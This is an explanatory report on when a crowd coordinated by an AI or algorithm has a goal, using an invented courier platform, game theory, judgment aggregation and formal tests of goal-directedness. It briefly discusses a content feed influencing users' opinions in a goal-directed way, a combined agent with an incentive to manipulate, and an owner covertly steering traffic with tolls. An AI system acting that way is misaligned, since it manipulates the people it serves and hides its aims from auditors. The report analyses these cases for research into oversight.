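# Where goals reside when a central AI coordinates many people

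## What it means for a group coordinated by an AI to have a goal

Food delivery, ride-hailing, social media feeds, rent-setting programs for landlords and prediction markets all work in a similar way. Software collects data on what many people do and uses it to send back a price, a ranking, a forecast or a task. People adjust their behaviour in response, and the software collects data on the new behaviour. From outside, such a group can look as though it has a single goal. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied when this appearance is accurate and, when it is, what exactly has the goal.

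In this report, the coordinator is the central software or AI. The participants are the people or firms whose actions it collects and influences. The owner is the company or body that runs the coordinator and decides what it should maximise.

### A courier platform

Take an invented courier company in one city. It owns an app, a thousand riders use the app, and the software behind it assigns the orders and sets the pay. One round takes about a minute:

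1. The riders' phones report where they are, which offers they took or refused, and how long each delivery lasted. Customers place new orders.
2. For every open order, the software estimates how long each nearby rider would need and how likely that rider is to say yes at a given rate of pay. It then picks the riders and rates with the lowest expected cost, where cost means pay plus 20 cents for every minute a customer waits.
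3. The software sends out the offers and shows all riders a map of current pay by district.
4. Riders accept, refuse, log off or cycle somewhere better paid.
5. The phones report all this, and the next round starts from it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the courier platform's software does all three. Each rider does too, by watching the map, choosing a district and going there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Such a loop can dampen or amplify the system's behaviour, and the courier platform can have both kinds. In a dampening loop, pay jumps in a district, riders arrive, waits shorten and pay drops again. In an amplifying loop, a district with few riders has slow deliveries,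 which drive customers away, and as orders fall, more riders leave.

Suppose this decline in the outer district continues for a year, and most of the restaurants there close their accounts. The company regrets the lost sales. The cost formula has no term for districts, and the riders only went where the pay was better. Someone looking at a map of deliveries could still say that the platform is trying to move the city's food trade into the centre.

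### Where the goal could be

The owner is the obvious place to look for the group's goal, since the company has a board, a budget and targets, and it chose the cost formula. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets a goal an "entity" and whatever the entity deploys to reach it a "system". In one of their examples, the entity is a delivery firm that sets the routes and wants parcels to arrive cheaply and on time. Each driver is part of the firm's system but is also an entity, with goals about how to drive the truck and hand over the parcels. The firm reliably achieves its goal only if the drivers' goals align with its own.

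The goal could instead lie in the coordinator's objective, the quantity that its makers built, trained or told the software to maximise or minimise. This can differ from what the owner wants. The company cares about profit over several years, while the formula counts tonight's pay and waiting minutes.

The goal could instead belong to the participants, a thousand riders who mostly want a decent hourly rate and may also want to avoid hills. The group's goal would then be either a combination of their individual goals or an aim they share, as when riders agree in a group chat to refuse jobs under €5.

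The rules that connect people are a less obvious candidate for where the goal resides. If a rule sends riders who refuse three offers to the back of the queue, removing it may change where deliveries end up, even with the same people and the same cost formula. One kind of rule, called an aggregation rule, turns many individual inputs into one group output, such as a vote, a price or a ranking.

A goal may also belong to the whole group, meaning the owner, software, riders and rules taken together. Chin and colleagues think that even something as loose as an academic field can have a goal in this way. Nobody set mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but anyone who watches the field can reasonably infer that it has that goal. Chin and colleagues concede that attributing goals this way may be rather subjective.

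A last possibility is that the group's goal exists only in an observer's description. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This was useful advice about protecting a water pump, but few people would conclude from it that lightning has a goal.

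Several of these answers can be right at once. The company may well want fast deliveries while the group as a whole drifts towards something else.

### Objectives, best responses and equilibria

An objective, in the technical sense, is a number that rises as a goal is better met, so pursuing the goal means making the number large. An optimiser is anything that searches its options for one that scores well. The dispatch software is an optimiser in this sense because it compares possible pairings of riders and orders and picks the cheapest.

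Riders also make choices, and the best choice for each rider depends on what the others do. Suppose the centre produces 2,000 orders an hour and the outer district 500, every order pays €6, and the riders in each district share its orders equally. If *x* of the thousand riders work in the centre, each of them earns 12,000/*x* euros an hour, and each rider in the outer district earns 3,000/(1,000 − *x*). With 600 riders in the centre, those there earn €20 an hour and those in the outer district earn €7.50, so a rider in the outer district does best to move to the centre. Economists call this the rider's best response, meaning the action that serves a participant best given what everyone else does.

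As riders move, the centre gets crowded and its rate falls. With 800 riders in the centre and 200 outside, everyone earns €15 an hour. A rider who left the centre now would get 3,000/201, or €14.93, and one who came in would get 12,000/801, or €14.98, so nobody gains by moving alone. A state in which every participant is playing a best response is called a Nash equilibrium. Reaching one doesn't necessarily benefit the group. Here the riders earn €15,000 an hour in total however they spread out, as long as they can carry all the orders.

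A single formula gives the same split. Let

*F*(*x*) = 12,000 ln *x* + 3,000 ln(1,000 − *x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of *F* is 12,000/*x* − 3,000/(1,000 − *x*), which is exactly the gap between the two hourly rates, so *F* peaks where the gap closes, at 800. If the software raises pay in the outer district to €9, the 3,000 becomes 4,500 and the peak moves to about 727, and riders who look only at their own earnings would end up there as well. An observer with *F* in hand could predict the crowd without knowing anything about any particular rider.

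*F* is an as-if objective, meaning a function whose maximisation predicts what the group does, whether or not anyone holds it as a goal. No rider has heard of *F*, and it does not appear in the code. An emergent objective is an as-if objective of the group that differs from what the owner, the coordinator and each participant aim at. *F* meets that definition, though it is only a weak sort of goal and gives nobody reason for concern. The emptied district would be a more serious case if "concentrate trade in the centre" kept predicting what the platform did, in new circumstances as well as old ones. The group would then have an emergent objective that mattered to many restaurant owners.

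### A goal or a regular effect

Many outcomes occur regularly without being goals. Riders wear out their brake pads every winter, but worn brake pads are not the platform's goal. The usual way to tell whether an outcome is a goal is to ask what would happen if something blocked the route to it.

William James posed this question in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around it. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. The filings have a fixed path, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can take any number of paths to it. James took this flexibility as the mark of a mind, though one case he reports suggests that it may take very little mind. A headless frog with acid on its right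 knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one, and James left open what to conclude from this.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that prices for profit fits this definition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would lie there just the same if the pipe were wider.

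Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of ice, the mouse lands on the square it chose only three times in four, and otherwise on the opposite one. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that is after cheese should start going left. The new arrangement must last for many trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn of the change. The corresponding change for the courier platform would be closing a bridge for a season rather than for one evening.

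Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, dispatch software that engineers trained once and then froze might not count as an agent, while the same software together with engineers who retrain it every week could.

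A system that returns to the same state after a disturbance is easy to mistake for one that adapts. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses the example of a ball that rolls to the centre of a valley from wherever in the valley it starts. Riders who drift back to their 800–200 split after a rainstorm scatters them are doing something similar. But a fence halfway down the slope would stop the ball, because the ball can't change its route to get around it. Kenton and colleagues also note that Flint's account doesn't settle which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment, and this is what is in doubt with the courier platform.

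Suppose the riders avoided the outer district because nobody paid them for the empty ride back, and the city now pays for it. If deliveries recover, the decline was a by-product of unpaid return trips. But suppose the district kept emptying in some other way, perhaps because riders took the payment and cancelled the orders, or because each retraining made the software quote longer waits there. The end would then have stayed the same while the means changed, as with Romeo. A system is more goal-directed the better a goal predicts its behaviour and the more that behaviour would adapt to new circumstances.

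### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces what the electricity will do in the circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that the machine works as designed and follows the program. From the intentional stance, one ignores the circuits and the program, credits the machine with goals such as checkmate and with information about the board, and asks what the most rational move would be. Only the intentional stance was practical for the best chess programs of the day. The stance can be applied to anything, but it doesn't always help with prediction. Dennett noted a decade later that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that this description gives no predictive power,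 because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective matter.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes a mathematical problem similar to that of the lectern. Anything counts as maximising an objective that has the same value for every outcome. Such an objective avoids false predictions without predicting anything of interest. An as-if objective for the courier platform has to predict something of interest.

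If a group's goal lies in an observer's description of the group, that description can still capture something real. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and so foresee the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares. They would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. He also allowed that two rival interpretations of one person may predict that person's behaviour about equally well. The same could easily be true of a courier platform. "Concentrate trade in the centre" and "keep the riders' trips short" would produce much the same delivery map until some change in the city made their results differ.

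### Why inspecting the parts can fail

An auditor trying to explain the emptied district would find pay and waiting minutes in the code, and the riders, if asked, would talk about hourly earnings. Both accounts may be true and complete without mentioning the outer district. If the tendency lies in how software and riders respond to one another, the auditor can examine each part separately and miss it. The opposite mistake is to attribute to the whole group what one person knowingly caused. If a manager settled on 20 cents a minute knowing that it would drive riders out of the suburbs, talking about the group's goal would help that manager avoid blame.

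In machine learning, an actor-critic program is a simple example of a system with a goal that neither of its two parts has. The critic learns to predict accurately the reward that each action will bring, and the actor learns to pick actions with high predicted rewards. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the two together do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a faithful simplification of the two-part program. The result of a safety check can therefore depend on whether it examines the parts or the whole. A standard test for incentives suggests that neither component has a reason to manipulate its surroundings, but the combined agent does.

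A company, an algorithm and a thousand people are much more complex than two components in one program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that group agency may easily emerge once AI agents specialise and have to cooperate, whether someone orchestrates them or a market for AI services brings them together, but it is about groups of AI agents. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats findings from AI-only groups as a source of hypotheses about mixed groups, which researchers then have to study directly. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) quotes an earlier paper by Tsvetkova and colleagues, which says that outcomes in mixed networks "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone". For the courier platform, direct study would mean changing the pay or the rules and watching how riders and software respond together over weeks. The company can run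 that experiment whenever it likes, but an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation.

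## When many separate aims add up to one objective, and when they do not

The thousand riders in the courier example maximise *F* without knowing it, and the same thing happens in a large class of situations that game theorists call potential games. In a potential game, one function keeps track of everybody's incentives at once. Whenever one participant does something different and the rest carry on as before, this function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that participant's own payoff. With *uᵢ* for the payoff of participant *i* and *P* for the potential,

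*P*(new choice, others) − *P*(old choice, others) = *uᵢ*(new choice, others) − *uᵢ*(old choice, others),

and the same *P* has to work for every participant. Robert Rosenthal described the best-known family of such games, congestion games, in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out the general theory in 1996.

Lecturers at the University of Edinburgh define a congestion game as one in which players choose among resources, such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. The potential is the sum, over all roads, of each road's cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. If a driver moves from a road with five users to one with two, the potential loses the first road's cost with five users, which was the driver's old cost, and gains the second road's cost with three users, which is the driver's new cost. Any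 move that lowers a driver's cost therefore lowers the potential by the same amount. Since a finite number of drivers can spread out over the roads in only so many ways, such moves must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

*F* is constructed the same way, with earnings in place of costs. The sum 12,000/1 + 12,000/2 + … + 12,000/*x* is very nearly 12,000 ln *x* plus a constant.

### Two roads and a toll

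A crowd may optimise a function that nobody would want it to optimise. In the standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, drivers keep switching to it until they all use it (*x* = 1) and everyone's trip takes an hour.

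The potential here is (1 − *x*) + *x*²/2. The first term adds up a constant travel time of one hour over the drivers on the wide road, and the second adds up the narrow road's travel time as its share of drivers grows from 0 to *x*. The slope, *x* − 1, is negative until *x* reaches 1, so the potential is lowest at *x* = 1, where the drivers end up. Total travel time is instead (1 − *x*) + *x*², because a share 1 − *x* of the drivers spend one hour each and a share *x* spend *x* hours each. This is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where the average trip takes 0.75 hours, compared with 1 hour at *x* = 1.

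The two functions differ because each driver who takes the narrow road slows down everyone already on it, and drivers ignore that delay when they choose a road. A toll equal to *x*, in units of money worth an hour of a driver's time, makes them take it into account. The narrow road then costs 2*x* in time and money together, the potential becomes (1 − *x*) + *x*², which is the same as total travel time, and the drivers settle at *x* = 1/2. They are no better off than before, because those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half-hour, while those on the wide road still need an hour. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, unless the collector returns the money to the drivers.

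A coordinator that sets the toll can also change the function that the drivers jointly optimise. With a toll of *c* times *x*, the drivers settle at *x* = 1/(1 + *c*). An owner with petrol stations on the wide road might set *c* = 3 and send three-quarters of the traffic past them. The average trip would take about 0.81 hours, which is still quicker than with no toll, so travel times alone would give drivers little reason for suspicion. The drivers care only about their own time and money under any of these tolls, but what they jointly optimise depends on the toll and therefore on the owner.

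An owner who wants the lowest total cost may be unable to find it. Meyers and Schulz (2008) classified many variants of this minimisation problem for congestion games and found that a large number are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For some variants, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP. Other variants are easy, so whether a coordinator can find the minimum it claims to seek depends on the network and its cost functions.

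### Crowds without a potential

Suppose a new rider learns the trade by waiting outside the same restaurants as an experienced rider, who would rather not share the orders. The newcomer follows, the experienced rider moves on, and this repeats until both are back where they started. Each move benefits the rider who makes it. A potential would have to rise with every move and still return to its original value at the end of the round, which is impossible, so none exists for this pair.

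In *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, Sandholm (2009) split a game into component games, one for each set of "active" players, meaning those whose choices could influence payoffs in that component. He showed that the original game has a potential if and only if, in every component, all active players have identical payoffs. For two riders, this means that if we remove the part of each rider's payoff that depends on only one rider's choice, the rest must be the same for both. In the chase, the rest is opposite for the two riders, because the newcomer gains from being together what the experienced rider loses.

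Sandholm also showed that the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs, so it omits side effects on people who can do nothing about them. If riders park their bicycles across a pavement and pedestrians have no other route, the potential may predict the riders' behaviour perfectly while leaving out the effect on pedestrians.

Differences in taste can also keep separate aims from adding up to one objective. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which everyone dislikes crowding, but each in their own way. Such a game always has at least one equilibrium, but players who take turns moving to their best option can cycle without reaching one. From any starting point, some sequence of best responses does reach an equilibrium, so the order in which people move can decide whether they ever settle. Software that sends out offers one at a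 time has some control over that order.

Groups that vote face a similar problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Three riders are deciding how to spend a fund:

- Ana prefers bonuses to insurance and insurance to new bikes.
- Ben prefers insurance to new bikes and new bikes to bonuses.
- Cleo prefers new bikes to bonuses and bonuses to insurance.

Bonuses beat insurance, insurance beats new bikes, and new bikes beat bonuses, each by two votes to one. No single objective can describe this group, since it would have to score bonuses above insurance, insurance above bikes, and bikes above bonuses. Revealed-preference tests look for cycles of this kind to check whether a record of choices could have come from a single objective. If the riders vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda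 can therefore get any of the three results, and an outsider who saw only the final vote might mistake it for the will of the group.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and give nobody the power to dictate the result.

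### Reasonable people, unreasonable majority

A group can run into trouble even on yes-or-no questions if the answers depend on one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a company whose workers own it. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and buy a guard against electrocution. All of them agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers judge as follows:

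| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker is consistent, but majorities accept each of the three reasons for the sacrifice and reject the sacrifice itself. If a chairperson takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the company buys the guard against every worker's wishes. If the workers vote only on the sacrifice, they keep their pay, but as a group they can't give a coherent reason. They could also keep the "no" and overturn one of the three majorities that accepted the reasons. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where judges may vote separately on whether a contract was valid, whether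 the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable.

List and Pettit proved that the dilemma extends well beyond majority voting. They showed that no rule that takes any set of consistent individual judgments as input, and treats all people alike and all propositions alike, can always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that the group accepts each proposition or its negation, and deductively closed means that it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

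To prove this for three people, suppose the first accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. Then two people accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". A rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike must give the same answer for all three propositions. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, then by completeness it must accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

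A group that wants consistent judgments must therefore give something up. It can let some questions take priority, as the chairperson does by polling the workers on the reasons alone, but people may disagree about which questions are the reasons and which is the conclusion. It can give one person or a board the authority to settle conflicts, as many companies do. It can also accept only what a very large majority supports, though it would then leave a great deal undecided. With *k* questions to decide, consistency is certain if each judgment needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group, which is three-quarters for four questions and 90% for ten.

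The remaining option is for the members' views to converge, but they don't have to agree fully. The members only need to be able to line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle.

Combining preferences over separate options differs from combining judgments on connected questions, and List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compared their theorem with the established results on preferences. In both cases, to know what the group will do, one has to know the rule for combining members' views as well as the views themselves. In simulations by Jørgensen and colleagues, the voting rule also made a large difference to how well a country could be treated as a single agent.

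### How a group becomes an agent

The discursive dilemma led Pettit (2003) to argue, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, that some groups have minds of their own. He starts with any group that has a common purpose. To pursue it, the group has to make judgments about opportunities and means, which accumulate over time. Eventually the group faces a question to which only one answer is consistent with its past judgments, but its members may vote for the other answer.

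His example is a political party with three members, A, B and C. In March it announces that it won't raise taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide on the rest of the budget. A is against higher taxes and would pay for more defence by cutting other spending. B is also against higher taxes and would cut defence to spend more elsewhere. C wants more of both and would raise taxes to pay for it. Each member's position is consistent, but if the party decides each issue by majority vote, it promises more defence, more of everything else and no tax rise.

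Pettit argues that a party that went on like this would become a laughing-stock and couldn't effectively promote any purpose. It also couldn't just drop an old commitment every time one became inconvenient, because nobody would take its commitments seriously. So it has to let past judgments decide some present ones, even against the current majority. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason". He calls a group that does it an integrate, and counts it as an agent in its own right. Any other group is only an aggregate, such as the general public, which may tell pollsters that it wants lower taxes and higher spending. Nobody can hold the public to account for the contradiction, since it has no procedure for keeping its opinions consistent.

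If the worker-owned company follows the chairperson's method, it intends to give up the pay rise at a moment when no worker intends this. The decision then leads the workers to form their own intentions to go along with it. Pettit doesn't think this adds anything mysterious, because copying all the members, with their judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also copy the group's judgments. He also concedes that such a group has no perception or memory of its own and forms views only on the few matters that concern its purpose. He calls such groups persons, but "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic" ones.

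List (2021) takes the comparison with robots further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representations. Firms, courts, states and some AI systems can meet these conditions. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. He expects new technology, including "technologically augmented social systems", to blur the boundary between group agents and AI systems.

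List argues that we should take group agents literally because we need them to explain behaviour. Economists can't make good sense of what firms do without treating them as agents with goals, and the same goes for states in theories of international relations. If a good science can't do without something, he argues, that is a provisional reason to believe it exists. Dennett would count a firm as an agent simply because treating it as one predicts so much of its behaviour. For List, a firm is an agent because it meets the three conditions, and successful prediction is evidence that it does.

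List doesn't count every group that acts together as an agent. Pedestrians on the same street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike or villagers who jointly provide a public good. The strikers and villagers may share an intention and achieve something together, but each person remains the agent of their own actions. A thousand riders who refuse low-paying jobs would not be a group agent just because they did this. Their employer, which has a board and a budget, is a much better candidate.

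### Objections to group agents

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that to say what a group believes is to say what all or most of its members believe. Pettit's worker-owned company is a good counterexample, because the company accepts what every worker rejects. It shows that a headcount on a question doesn't always give the company's view on that question. But the votes on the three reasons, together with the rule for combining them, could still explain the company's view completely, and Pettit himself accepts that they settle it. List answers that the connection can be so roundabout that the group level remains the only practical one for explanation. That may be true of a state, but it is hardly true of three workers and a chairperson.

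Another objection concerns whether groups have real intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the dispute back to the philosopher Peter French, who argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. On his view, people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, while a corporation has only "as-if" intentions, which others ascribe to it by analogy or for legal convenience. Pettit answers that brain tissue isn't inherently mental either, so it should be enough that a group is organised in the right way. This won't persuade readers who think that intentions require consciousness. The disagreement matters little for predicting what a courier platform will do, since an as-if objective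 is equally useful for prediction on either view, but it matters more for deciding whom to blame.

Flanagan (2018) points out that people can say what they intend, so a listener needs no theory of how the intention came about. A group can't report its own intention in this way, so an observer can identify it only by looking at whatever determines it. This weakens the worker-owned company as an example, because an observer can know that the company "intends" to give up the pay rise only after deciding that the votes on the reasons count and the vote on the conclusion doesn't.

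*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* checks this against legal practice by examining how later cases treat decisions in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma. In some of these decisions, only a minority of the justices support the Court's stated premises. If those premises carry as much weight in later cases as reasons that a majority supports, this suggests that lawyers treat the Court as having views of its own. If the majority's reasons carry more weight, this suggests that lawyers look instead to the views of the individual justices.

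Other researchers think we don't need a group mind to explain how people act together. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies experimentally how individuals align their intentions with one another.

List wants to hold groups responsible mainly because there can otherwise be harms for which nobody is adequately held responsible. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility, and that AI systems may create similar gaps. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only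 if their makers build them to act as moral agents or someone else accepts liability. A published comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

List mostly discusses groups and AI systems side by side, but a crowd coordinated by an AI contains both. Philosophers have started to consider such mixed groups. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

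### What a coordinator adds

A coordinator can supply much of the consistency that Pettit's groups have to work hard for. Three human dispatchers who voted on assignments could end up in a Condorcet cycle, but the courier software can't, because its cost formula gives each option one number, and numbers can always be ranked without a cycle. In List and Pettit's terms, the company has taken the authority route. The decisions are consistent because one party fixed the weights, and the formula doesn't include the riders' opinions about how to trade off pay against waiting.

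The software also has the perception and memory that Pettit found missing in groups. It receives the locations of a thousand phones and can record every refusal. A political party needs members who remember in September what it promised in March, but the platform can apply last year's data without anyone at the company recalling it.

Software can have this kind of memory and still fail to keep commitments. If engineers retrain it every week, each version may be internally consistent and still reverse what an earlier version did. Restaurants that moved to the outer district because deliveries there were fast in spring may find by autumn that a new version has different priorities. Pettit's condition requires consistency over time, so to meet it someone has to compare each new version with what the platform has already promised or led people to expect.

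It is also doubtful whether the riders belong to the resulting agent. In Pettit's account, members who never vote can endorse a procedure by not leaving or protesting when they could, provided everyone knows they could. Riders who have never heard of the cost formula can hardly have endorsed it in that sense, and those who depend on the income may not feel free to leave. The company and its software could then be an agent that acts on the riders without including them.

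A consistent coordinator also doesn't guarantee that the crowd will serve its objective. A navigation app with perfect data and memory could try to minimise each driver's travel time on Pigou's two roads by always recommending whichever road is quicker at that moment. Its advice would be correct for each driver, but it would send them all onto the narrow road, and the average trip would take an hour instead of 45 minutes.

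## Formal tests of whether a group acts as one agent

Someone applying List's conditions for group agency must still judge whether a courier platform meets them. Computer scientists have tried to turn this judgement into a calculation. Most of their methods deal with a single system, such as a mouse in a maze, and follow Dennett in attributing a goal to it when that helps predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues built on these methods to test whether a group acts as one agent.

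### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description lists how a system reacts to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. Each description gives some probability to what the system actually did, and an observer who starts with even odds can combine the two with Bayes' rule:

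P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Both probabilities on the right are averages over many possible descriptions. An account that needs hundreds of rules therefore starts at a disadvantage, because it is only one of a vast number of rule lists the observer had to consider.

A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as a device ("heat when the room is colder than the setting") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting"). The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo also just reacts to the board, but describing its reactions would take an enormous list of numbers, so it is much simpler to describe as an agent ("it wants to win").

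Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a marker that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method compares the probability that the marker is a device, which reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, with the probability that it is an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, a device was more than 200 million times as probable as an agent. When it went straight to a balloon, an agent was about 900 times as probable as a device. An agent was also much more probable when the marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

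In another run, the marker set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. Models of agents with one fixed goal predicted this path worse than models of devices did, but models of agents that could occasionally change goals predicted it far better than either. So whether the marker was judged to be an agent depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

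Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only what a system did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. The rock that blocks a pipe could therefore be classified as an agent. The method also works poorly when a system has very few options, because a single choice between left and right already has the shortest possible description.

### Experiments that separate ends from means

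Kenton and colleagues turn their adaptation test into a procedure for identifying a system's goals. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. For the mouse on the ice, the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records whether the mouse's policy changes.

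The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. To see which matters to the mouse for its own sake, the experimenter can break the link between its position and its chance of getting cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that all agents play best responses.

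The courier company could run a similar experiment by paying a flat hourly wage for a few months. If riders stopped moving to busy districts, they had been doing it for the money. If they kept going there, they may like being busy.

The procedure can also reveal goals that nobody wrote into an objective. Everitt and colleagues proposed that a content feed should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would normally fit such a model to the clicks of past users, whose opinions the feed had already influenced. If people became easier to sway, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommendations. By the adaptation test, the feed would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

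The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If riders care about pay but the model contains only orders, the procedure will label orders as the goal.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal.
2. For each level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its level of skill.
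3. Pick the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to each action.
4. Subtract the accuracy of pure guessing.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards it, and guessing gives 0.5. The score is

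(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and so does any system when it is scored on something it can't affect.

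The score measures the evidence for a goal against chance, and it adds up over repeated decisions. Suppose "concentrate trade in the centre" predicts the direction of the courier platform's weekly changes with 80% accuracy. Over a year, the score is 52 × 0.19, or about 10, so the year's record is more than 20,000 times as probable under this goal as under coin-flipping. But unpaid rides back from the outer district might predict the record just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method includes mechanical explanations like this one, while MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal only with chance.

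Easier goals produce lower scores. In one experiment, a player had to cross a small grid next to a cliff. An optimal player scored 37.8 when the target was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares, because many other ways of playing would also reach the larger target. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The player always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one it actually had.

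MacDermott and colleagues also criticise Kenton's procedure because someone must first label certain variables as mechanisms, and whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on whether those labels are present. Their own score has a different weakness. It measures prediction only under the conditions the system normally meets, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one different opening move takes them to different parts of the grid. They suggest also calculating the score under interventions, which would combine the two approaches.

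### Replacing many players with one

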